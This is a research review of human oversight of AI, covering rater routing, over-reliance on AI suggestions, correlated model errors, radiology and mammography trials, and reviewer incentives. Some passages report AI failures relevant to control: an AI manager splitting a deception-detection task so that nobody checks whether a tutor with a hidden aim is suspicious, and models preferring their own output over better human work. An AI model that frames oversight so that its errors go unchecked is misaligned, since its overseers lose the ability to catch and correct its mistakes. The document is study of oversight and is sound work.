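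On some tasks, the routers also missed many of the same questions. On the robot plans and the two deception tasks, about 59% of the questions that only the people got right were missed by both the consistency rule and the router that read the questions. On the other tasks, this figure was 3% or 4%. Switching from one method to the other would therefore recover few of the missed corrections on the tasks where safety was most directly at stake.

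### Showing people candidate answers

Both teams also tried to improve people's performance. Xu and colleagues showed raters GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, but only for questions on which the model's confidence was low. On the 122 such questions in the test set, individual raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%.

Most of the improvement came on questions the AI got right, where accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions the AI got wrong, accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be chance. Xu and colleagues describe this pattern as over-reliance, and people did take a suggestion 61% of the time when the AI was wrong. However, they were no less accurate on those questions than people without help, so any correct answers they lost by following the AI were at least matched by others they gained.

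The help seems to have worked best when it made an answer easier to check. Raters who had missed a detail in a long story could use a suggestion to go back and find it. On tedious questions, raters could accept a wrong suggestion in place of the careful work that would have led them to the right answer. They also tended to overlook the second suggestion when it was correct.

Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by showing up to three answers in random order, without the AI's confidence, but it made little difference. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on deceptive reports and 16% of the time on users' preferences. The order of the list can't explain this, because it was random. The explanation Sonnet wrote for its top answer may have been more persuasive.

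With this help, people's accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, because they did better on the questions Sonnet got right. The opportunity fell from 12.7% to about 7%, and the oracle ceiling fell from 78% to about 72%.

The two results may differ because Xu and colleagues used the method only where the AI was unsure, while Shi and colleagues used it everywhere, including where the AI was confidently wrong. Sonnet could also search the web when it answered the web-search questions alone, but not when it wrote suggestions. Accuracy on those questions fell by 26 points with the suggestions, and would probably have fallen less if Sonnet had had web access when writing them.

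Even after a router chose between the raters' answers and the AI's, accuracy on Sonnet's errors was still 7.2 points lower with the suggestions than without them. In the earlier fact-checking experiment, new raters did better with evidence alone, but neither of these studies tested giving raters only evidence.

### Splitting the task into parts

The other form of help divided each question into smaller ones and gave people only the parts the AI was unsure about. In Xu and colleagues' version, GPT-5-mini split a question into about nine parts on average, passed a fifth of them to people, and combined all the answers into a final one.

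This helped where the parts were independent. On web-search questions that required several facts, people could look up each missing fact separately, and 11 of 20 final answers were right, compared with 9 for unaided people and 6 for the AI. On long stories, accuracy rose from 6 of 16 to 10 of 16, but the AI had answered nearly every part itself and also got 10 right working alone, so people contributed almost nothing.

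On graduate-level science questions, the number of right answers fell from 6 of 12 to 1. Many of these questions require someone to weigh several constraints at once, and on some the AI was confidently wrong about a part that nobody else then checked. (Unaided people may have had some help on these questions, because the right answer was always listed first, and they picked the first option more often than on other tasks.)

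On the deception tasks, all 17 final answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini had divided the topic of each conversation into parts and left out the question to be answered. In one transcript, a tutor with a hidden aim talked to a user about gardening. GPT-5-mini turned it into ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. People saw only 2% to 13% of the parts, depending on the task, so they had little chance to notice the omission. Answering "no" every time would probably have got a few of the innocent transcripts right, so the final answers may not have addressed the question.

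An AI manager can be competent at every part of a task and still divide it so that nobody is responsible for the part that matters. People who answer only the parts they receive can't correct this, however skilled they are.

Shi and colleagues changed the method to deal with it. The AI, now Gemini, had to state the overall aim and explain how each part served it, and raters reviewed the final answer. On the SHADE-Arena logs, raters then got 72% right, compared with about 61% unaided. Gemini alone also got 72%, so it is unclear whether the raters added anything.

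Splitting the tasks into parts divided the work less than it seemed to, because Gemini filled in its own answer wherever it was confident. On the cultural questions, it filled in 96% of the parts. In one comparison of two replies, it had already answered the part "Which option is better overall?" Three unaided raters had chosen the reply the user preferred, but three others who saw Gemini's answers all chose the other one. Across all the tasks, people's accuracy where Gemini was wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, although their overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%. They also became more confident, so the router chose their answers more often.

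These comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because Shi and colleagues recruited separately for each form of help and have no record of assigning people at random. Small flaws in the data can also change the results. In an early version, the web-search questions had about seven unaided raters each but only about three with help. Because larger groups vote more accurately, this imbalance alone reversed the apparent effect of assistance until the researchers corrected it. Still, both forms of help produced a drop of about 15 points on the AI's errors, which is a lot to attribute to differences between the groups.

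### People compared with a second AI

A second AI is usually cheaper than three people, so people need to add something it can't. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard identity to show how often two judges will make the same error. For any two judges with error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, whose errors have correlation $\rho$,

$$\Pr(\text{both wrong}) = e_1e_2 + \rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}.$$

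On Shi and colleagues' test questions, Sonnet was wrong 33.0% of the time, Gemini 35.1% and the people 35.4%. With the correlations given earlier (0.60 between the two models, 0.41 between people and models), the formula implies that Sonnet and Gemini would both be wrong on 25% of questions, and Sonnet and the people on 21%. The people were therefore the better partner for Sonnet, although they were slightly less accurate than Gemini. If the correlation stayed at 0.41, their accuracy could fall to about 53% before they shared as many errors with Sonnet as Gemini does. Benefiting from this would still require a router that can identify which questions to send to people.

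Choosing a second AI from another company doesn't reliably keep it from making the same mistakes as the first. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and used two methods to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other method, that share rose slightly. The share depended about as much on the models' own error rates as on the correlation.

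Adding more AIs has limited value too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula for the number of independent votes in a panel of $k$ judges then gives

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1+8\times0.39} \approx 2.2.$$

Adding more similar models could not raise the total above about 2.6. The panel got 72.0% right and its best member 71.8%. The equivalent total for human annotators on these questions was 5.8, though a majority vote of human annotators also determined the correct answers, which may favour them.

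There is some evidence that AIs' errors become more alike as the models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found this trend across models of different ability, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the errors of two different kinds of AI judge remained correlated when the researchers switched to each company's more capable models. If the trend continues, a second AI will be a weaker check on the first. None of this work establishes whether AIs' errors are also becoming more like people's, which is what matters for deciding whether people will be a better check.

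### What a stronger AI would leave for people

Neither team tested the strongest models of late 2026 or used experts. Suppose an AI were right 95% of the time on tasks like these, and people stayed as accurate as they were in each study, both when the AI was wrong and when it was right. The opportunity would then be 1.4% on Xu and colleagues' figures, with a risk 27 times as large, and 1.8% on Shi and colleagues' figures, with a risk 12 times as large. Routers that gained less than a point when the risk was 1.2 times the opportunity would have very little chance of any gain at these ratios.

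The web-search questions provide a small test of this within one study. Unaided people got 80% of them right. Sonnet got 81%, and accuracy rose by 4.6 points when its answers were combined with those of the people. Gemini got 89%, and combining answers by the same simple rule added only 0.4 points. The people were the same in both cases, so an AI lead of 9 points was enough to remove nearly all of the benefit.

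Experts might keep an advantage for longer, especially on specialised questions where untrained people can do little more than guess. The studies leave open both this and whether people would be better at spotting a stronger AI's errors, which could be odd mistakes that anyone would notice.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence about those odd mistakes. The researchers wrote 136 questions that people find easy and leading models sometimes get wrong, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They gave these questions, each with three close variants, to 18 recent models. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, still did better than individual people. It was right on 97.8% of attempts, while people got 90.8% of the original questions right, even though the researchers had kept only questions that at least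 three of four people could answer.

People and models still had different weaknesses. In the larger pool from which the researchers chose the final questions, people were least accurate on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76%) and most accurate on visual ones (84%). The models showed the opposite pattern on the final questions, averaging 98% on mathematical tasks and 83% on visual ones. About three-quarters of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image. A person supervising these models would do well to focus on checking visual tasks rather than mathematical ones.

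Within a category, though, the failures were hard to predict. When one of the better models failed a question, it usually got all three close variants right on every attempt. About half of the shortfall in reliability came from questions a model got right on some attempts and wrong on others, so asking it several times could reveal the problem. The other half came from questions it got wrong every time, where its answers would look consistent. Different models also tended to fail on the same variant. In one group of four questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, so asking a second AI would often have confirmed the mistake.

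## Evidence from medicine and from AI-run research

Most of the people in the experiments so far were new to the work they were judging. A radiologist or an experienced researcher may know things that neither an online recruit nor an AI knows, so professionals should have a better chance of improving on a strong AI. Researchers have tested this in medicine with randomised experiments. The evidence on AI research comes mostly from organisations describing their own work, which helps show where people still step in but is much weaker evidence of what difference they make.

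### Radiologists with an AI's predictions

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI used only the X-ray and gave a probability for each abnormality, such as a cloudy patch in the lungs. The researchers treated the average judgement of five chest specialists, who had both the X-ray and the history, as the correct answer.

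The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, their estimates moved closer to the AI's (the average gap shrank by 18%), but on average they became no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked. An ideal combination of their unaided judgements with the AI's predictions would have had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone.

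The average effect was small because the predictions helped in some cases and did roughly as much harm in others. They helped radiologists when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and made them worse when the AI was unsure. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, and harmed the performance of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI, but neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones.

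To explain the harm, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combine the two sources of evidence:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,\ell_A + d\,\ell_H$$

Here $p$ is the probability a radiologist reports after seeing the AI's prediction, $\ell_H$ is the log-odds of their own estimate without it, and $\ell_A$ is the strength of the AI's evidence (the logarithm of its likelihood ratio). An ideal reasoner has $b = d = 1$ and includes in $\ell_A$ only the evidence that the AI's prediction adds to what they already know. The best fit to the radiologists' reports had $b = 0.26$ and $d = 0.88$, so they gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray.

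In this model, giving good advice too little weight does no harm by itself, because the estimate still moves in the right direction, though not far enough. Ignoring the overlap can move it in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality, and for one patient the radiologist's own estimate is 40% and the AI's is 30%. If the radiologist treats the AI's prediction as independent evidence, it counts in favour of the abnormality because 30% is well above 10%, and the fitted weights would raise the radiologist's estimate to about 50%. But the radiologist has already allowed for the suspicious signs in the X-ray. If the AI usually gives more than 30% to patients who look this suspicious and do have the abnormality, its prediction is a reason to lower the estimate.

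The researchers estimate that ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and their own misdirected radiologists in 22.5% of assessments. Seeing the AI's prediction did make those assessments worse. Amin and colleagues' theoretical model, in which people count shared facts twice, seems to describe these radiologists fairly well.

### Giving each case to one party

Agarwal and colleagues then used their results to choose among three ways of diagnosing each patient: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. They considered one abnormality at a time and based the choice only on the AI's prediction. They priced a radiologist's reading at \$10 and tried a range of costs for a missed diagnosis.

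The best policy for detecting cloudy patches in the lungs left almost every case to the AI if a missed diagnosis cost less than about \$100. When a missed diagnosis was expensive enough, radiologists took part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they worked without the AI's prediction. The most accurate policy made fewer costly errors than radiologists reading every case unaided, and saved \$4.90 per patient in radiologists' time.

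Routing by the AI's confidence worked here because the radiologists were more accurate than the AI where it was unsure. Xu and colleagues' online recruits mostly had no such advantage. The radiologists' advantage may have come partly from having the clinical history. If so, radiologists would add less to an AI that could also read it. The AI was an image classifier that first appeared in 2019, so 51% is a poor guide to how much a current system would leave to people.

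The best policy hid the AI's prediction from radiologists because they used it badly. If they had combined the evidence correctly, the best policy would have shown them the prediction in most of the cases they handled, so better training might change which policy is best. The policy is a calculation from the experiment's data, and no hospital used it to assign patients. Radiologists who knew they were getting only the cases that were difficult for the AI might read them differently.

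In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) developed a way to predict how well a division of work will perform without modelling how people think. They tried it on an online fact-checking task. In *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), they planned a second round in which 2,000 participants would assess claims under policies chosen in advance. The method accurately predicted how well policies would perform on data it had not used.

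The fact-checkers, too, gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated how good their own information was. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the rest to people, along with its prediction. In radiology, by contrast, people usually did better without the prediction. But showing the fact-checkers the prediction added almost nothing, so in both tasks nearly all of the gain came from dividing the cases between people and the AI.

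### AI diagnosis and doctors, each alone

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has a far bigger lead over doctors than the X-ray classifier had. It coordinates several AI agents, which begin with limited information about a patient and then ask questions and order tests before settling on a diagnosis. Microsoft's study, published in *Science* in October 2026, tested it on 304 complex cases that had appeared in *The New England Journal of Medicine*, and on a second group closer to what emergency departments usually see. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results:

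| | Complex cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |
| Doctors, with reference materials | 36% | 47% |
| Doctors, without reference materials | 22% | not reported |

The EconoTimes account gives a single figure for doctors on the emergency cases. All of these scores come from the system or a doctor working separately, so the comparison can't show whether doctors would have corrected the system's errors or whether the system would have misled them. The doctors were also generalists working alone, according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026), while a hospital would normally bring in specialists for cases this hard.

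The two accuracies put some limits on what doctors could add. On the complex cases, they could at most correct the 17% that the system got wrong. If their errors were independent of the system's, only the doctors would be right on about 6% of cases and only the system on about 53%, so switching to the doctors' answer would do harm in almost nine times as many cases as it would help. On the emergency cases, the same assumption gives 9% and 42%, a ratio of about four and a half. Doctors may therefore have more to contribute on ordinary cases than on complex ones, although a router would still have to be very selective about which cases it sent them.

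Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that could replace this assumption with a measurement. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors who evaluate the patients independently. If the researchers can later establish the correct diagnoses, they can count how often only the doctor was right. They would need another experiment to learn what happens when doctors see the system's assessment first.

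In an earlier *Science* study, OpenAI's o1, now an old model, also outperformed doctors on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real emergency cases. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) recommends using such models for second opinions until researchers have tested them on new patients. This assumes that doctors can tell when to take the advice, but the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment often couldn't.

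Doctors might keep final authority for reasons other than accuracy. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes an argument by two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, that clinicians must remain accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes. Someone has to weigh a patient's circumstances, accept the risk and answer for the outcome. This is a reasonable argument for having a doctor decide on treatment with the patient, but not for letting the doctor overrule a diagnosis that the system is much more likely to get right.

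### How breast screening divides the work

Breast screening is one of the few areas where researchers have tested a division of work between people and AI on a large scale with real patients. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. Nearly all the scans are normal, so an AI that recognises most of the normal ones could save radiologists a great deal of work.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening by two radiologists or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and on higher-risk scans the software also marked suspicious areas. The AI's score thus determined how many radiologists read each scan, but people decided whom to call back for more tests.

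Germany's PRAIM study followed 463,094 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists still read each scan, and each could choose to use a viewer with AI. The software labelled a scan normal when its confidence was high. If a radiologist judged a scan normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues published MASAI's detection results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, and Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues published PRAIM's in *Nature Medicine* the same year:

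| | MASAI, with AI | MASAI, without AI | PRAIM, with AI | PRAIM, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 | 260,739 | 202,355 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women called back per 1,000 | 21 | 19 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

In MASAI, the AI group needed 61,248 readings by radiologists, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group. PRAIM kept both readers, so it had no comparable reduction. Its software labelled about 57% of scans normal, which gives an idea of how much reading a programme could avoid if it relied entirely on that label.

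Finding more cancers is good only if some of them would have done harm. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues therefore reported in *The Lancet* in 2026 how many women in MASAI had an interval cancer, meaning a cancer found after a clear screening and before the next one is due. There were 82 in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000) and 93 in the group screened without AI (1.76 per 1,000). The difference could easily be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI screening was no worse. Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers that came to light, compared with 73.8% without it, and the false-alarm rates were within about a tenth of a percentage point of each other.

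Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been noticed before the next screening. Some may have been dangerous cancers caught early, and others may never have needed treatment. Both kinds count as successes in the rise from 73.8% to 80.5%.

MASAI assigned women at random, so it is strong evidence that the arrangement as a whole caused the higher detection rate and the lower workload. It can't separate the effect of assigning radiologists by risk score from the effect of showing them the score and the marks. The trial shows that radiologists with AI can match or beat two radiologists without it, but because it had no group in which the AI worked alone, it doesn't show how much the radiologists added to the AI.

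PRAIM is weaker evidence about cause, because radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer and might have used it more on certain kinds of scan. The researchers adjusted for who read each scan and for the AI's prediction, and still estimated that detection was 17.6% higher with AI. Other differences between the groups could account for some of that increase.

PRAIM does, however, report how often the AI and the radiologists corrected each other, which few studies do. In the AI group, the AI's safety net issued alerts for 3,959 scans. Radiologists changed their minds on 1,077 of them and called back 541 women, of whom 204 had cancer. Radiologists also referred 8,032 scans for further discussion although the AI had labelled them normal. They called back 1,905 of the women, of whom 20 had cancer.

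The AI's corrections therefore found one cancer for every 2.7 women called back, and the radiologists' corrections found one for every 95. On these figures, a programme that let the AI clear the scans it labelled normal would have avoided 1,905 callbacks and missed at least 20 cancers among about 261,000 women. The figures may understate the radiologists' contribution, since they may look less carefully at a scan labelled "normal". Whether finding 20 cancers justifies all that reading and nearly 1,900 false alarms depends on what people value. More accurate AI would change the numbers, but people would still have to make that judgement.

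### Research tasks at OpenAI and Epoch AI

Research often has no right answer, whereas a mammogram has a fairly definite one, even if it takes two years to learn it. The person in charge of the research has to decide what was worth finding out. In November 2026, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* described the progress of OpenAI's own agents in research work. In October, the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

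The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. A manager who knew this would hand over the monitoring to the agents and keep a person closely involved in writing the serving code.

These figures describe OpenAI's work and don't isolate what caused the improvement. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so part of the rise could come from researchers learning what the agents were good at. They could also have started handing over harder tasks, in which case the rise understates the agents' progress. The remaining 54% doesn't measure the human contribution either. Some of those tasks may have needed one sentence of advice and others a complete redo, and a person might have failed at some of them too.

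In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Anyone using that index to decide how much supervision each model needed would have missed the 17-point gap.

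The models fell short by different amounts on different tasks. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the key findings. Most of these weaknesses are in choosing between things the model has already produced or could produce, and a person could help with them without doing the rest of the work. An editor can take a few minutes to send back a first draft or point out that the third result matters more than the first.

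Epoch found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. A model that edits its own report may therefore approve it for the same reasons it wrote it that way. Asking it for a confidence score is unlikely to reveal the problem. This is a good reason to have someone else judge the result, though a different AI could do this if its preferences were different enough.

Chen and colleagues' research agents outperformed experienced researchers, but on benchmarks that already defined success. Epoch's tasks left more of the judgement about quality to the model.

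Epoch's staff also had an advantage on these tasks, since they set the standard and know what the organisation's readers want. Detailed written guidance might close some of the gap. The test measured only the models working alone, so it shows where a person would probably help but not how much. To measure that, Epoch would need to compare a model's unaided report, a model's report with a few minutes of human editing, and a person's own report on the same tasks. The time each took would matter as much as the quality, since an editor who ends up redoing the analysis saves no time.

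### Keeping a reviewer attentive

Even a reviewer who can recognise the AI's errors has to keep looking for them. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on why this becomes more expensive as AI improves. When errors are rare, a reviewer spends nearly all of their effort on output that is already correct, and the organisation has to pay them more to keep checking it properly. An organisation may therefore give up on human review even when review would produce the best outcome, which Bastani and Cachon call a "human-AI contracting paradox".

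A simple calculation, which is not theirs, shows how this can happen. Suppose that checking an item costs the reviewer effort worth \$1, that a proper check always catches an error, and that nobody can see whether the reviewer really checked. The employer finds out only when an error gets through. It therefore pays a fee $w$ for each item and withholds it if that item turns out to be wrong. A reviewer who checks always keeps the fee and is left with $w - 1$ after the effort. One who approves everything unread loses the fee only when the AI was wrong. If the AI's error rate is $\varepsilon$, checking is worth the reviewer's while only if

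$$w - 1 \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,w, \quad\text{or}\quad w \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

Now suppose that each error that gets through costs the employer \$5,000:

| AI's error rate | Fee needed per item | Loss per item without review | Cheaper option for the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | \$10 | \$500 | Review |
| 2% | \$50 | \$100 | Review |
| 1% | \$100 | \$50 | No review |
| 0.1% | \$1,000 | \$5 | No review |

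At an error rate of 1%, a check that takes \$1 of effort would prevent an average loss of \$50, so it is worth doing. But the employer would have to pay \$100 to be sure the check is done, so accepting the errors is cheaper.

The employer is also better off with an AI that is wrong 10% of the time than with one that is wrong 1% of the time. The worse AI costs \$10 per item, because a reviewer catches all its errors, and the better one costs \$50. An AI that was wrong only 0.1% of the time, used without a reviewer, would be the best of all. The problem is greatest between these extremes, when errors are too rare to keep a reviewer alert cheaply but still common enough to be expensive. Among the responses Wharton lists, some organisations may prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged, while others may delay adopting AI, or rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures.

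Real employers rarely withhold pay for single items, but a good salary and the threat of losing it can have a similar effect. Employers can also plant errors to make it easier to tell whether a reviewer is checking. If 5% of the items were planted errors, a reviewer who approved everything would be caught on about 6% of items instead of 1%, and the fee needed would fall from \$100 to about \$17. This works only if reviewers can't tell the planted errors from the real ones.

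The cost falls much more when the AI's weaknesses are predictable. Suppose an AI makes ten errors in 1,000 items. If the errors could be anywhere, the employer has to pay a \$100 fee on every item, or \$100,000 in total, to prevent \$50,000 of losses. If all ten are in a group of 100 items that everyone can recognise in advance, the error rate in that group is 10% and the fee is only \$10, so the employer prevents the same losses for \$1,000. Wharton also concludes from Bastani and Cachon's work that organisations do better with an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others than with one that is equally reliable at everything.

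OpenAI's figures suggest that some weaknesses are predictable by task type, since its agents did much worse at serving code than at monitoring. But as developers fix known weaknesses, the remaining errors are likely to be rarer and more scattered. To reduce the work of oversight, developers could put some of the effort they spend on fixes into making failures easier to predict, for instance by training a model to state which kinds of task it does badly.

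Bastani and Cachon's argument is about incentives, and it needs evidence on how real reviewers behave. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's fact-checkers put in less effort when the AI was confident, which fits the argument. Screening radiologists are a partial counterexample. More than 990 of every 1,000 scans they read show no cancer, yet the pairs of radiologists working without AI in MASAI still found about three-quarters of the cancers that were eventually diagnosed. Training and professional duty may keep people attentive for less money than Bastani and Cachon's calculation implies, though Wharton warns that professional norms alone are not enough when an AI rarely fails.

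Extra pay also has little effect on mistakes that don't come from a lack of effort. Agarwal and colleagues offered some of their radiologists, chosen at random, a chance to win \$120 for accurate estimates. The bonus made no significant difference to the results. The radiologists were already considering the AI's predictions but combining them wrongly with their own.
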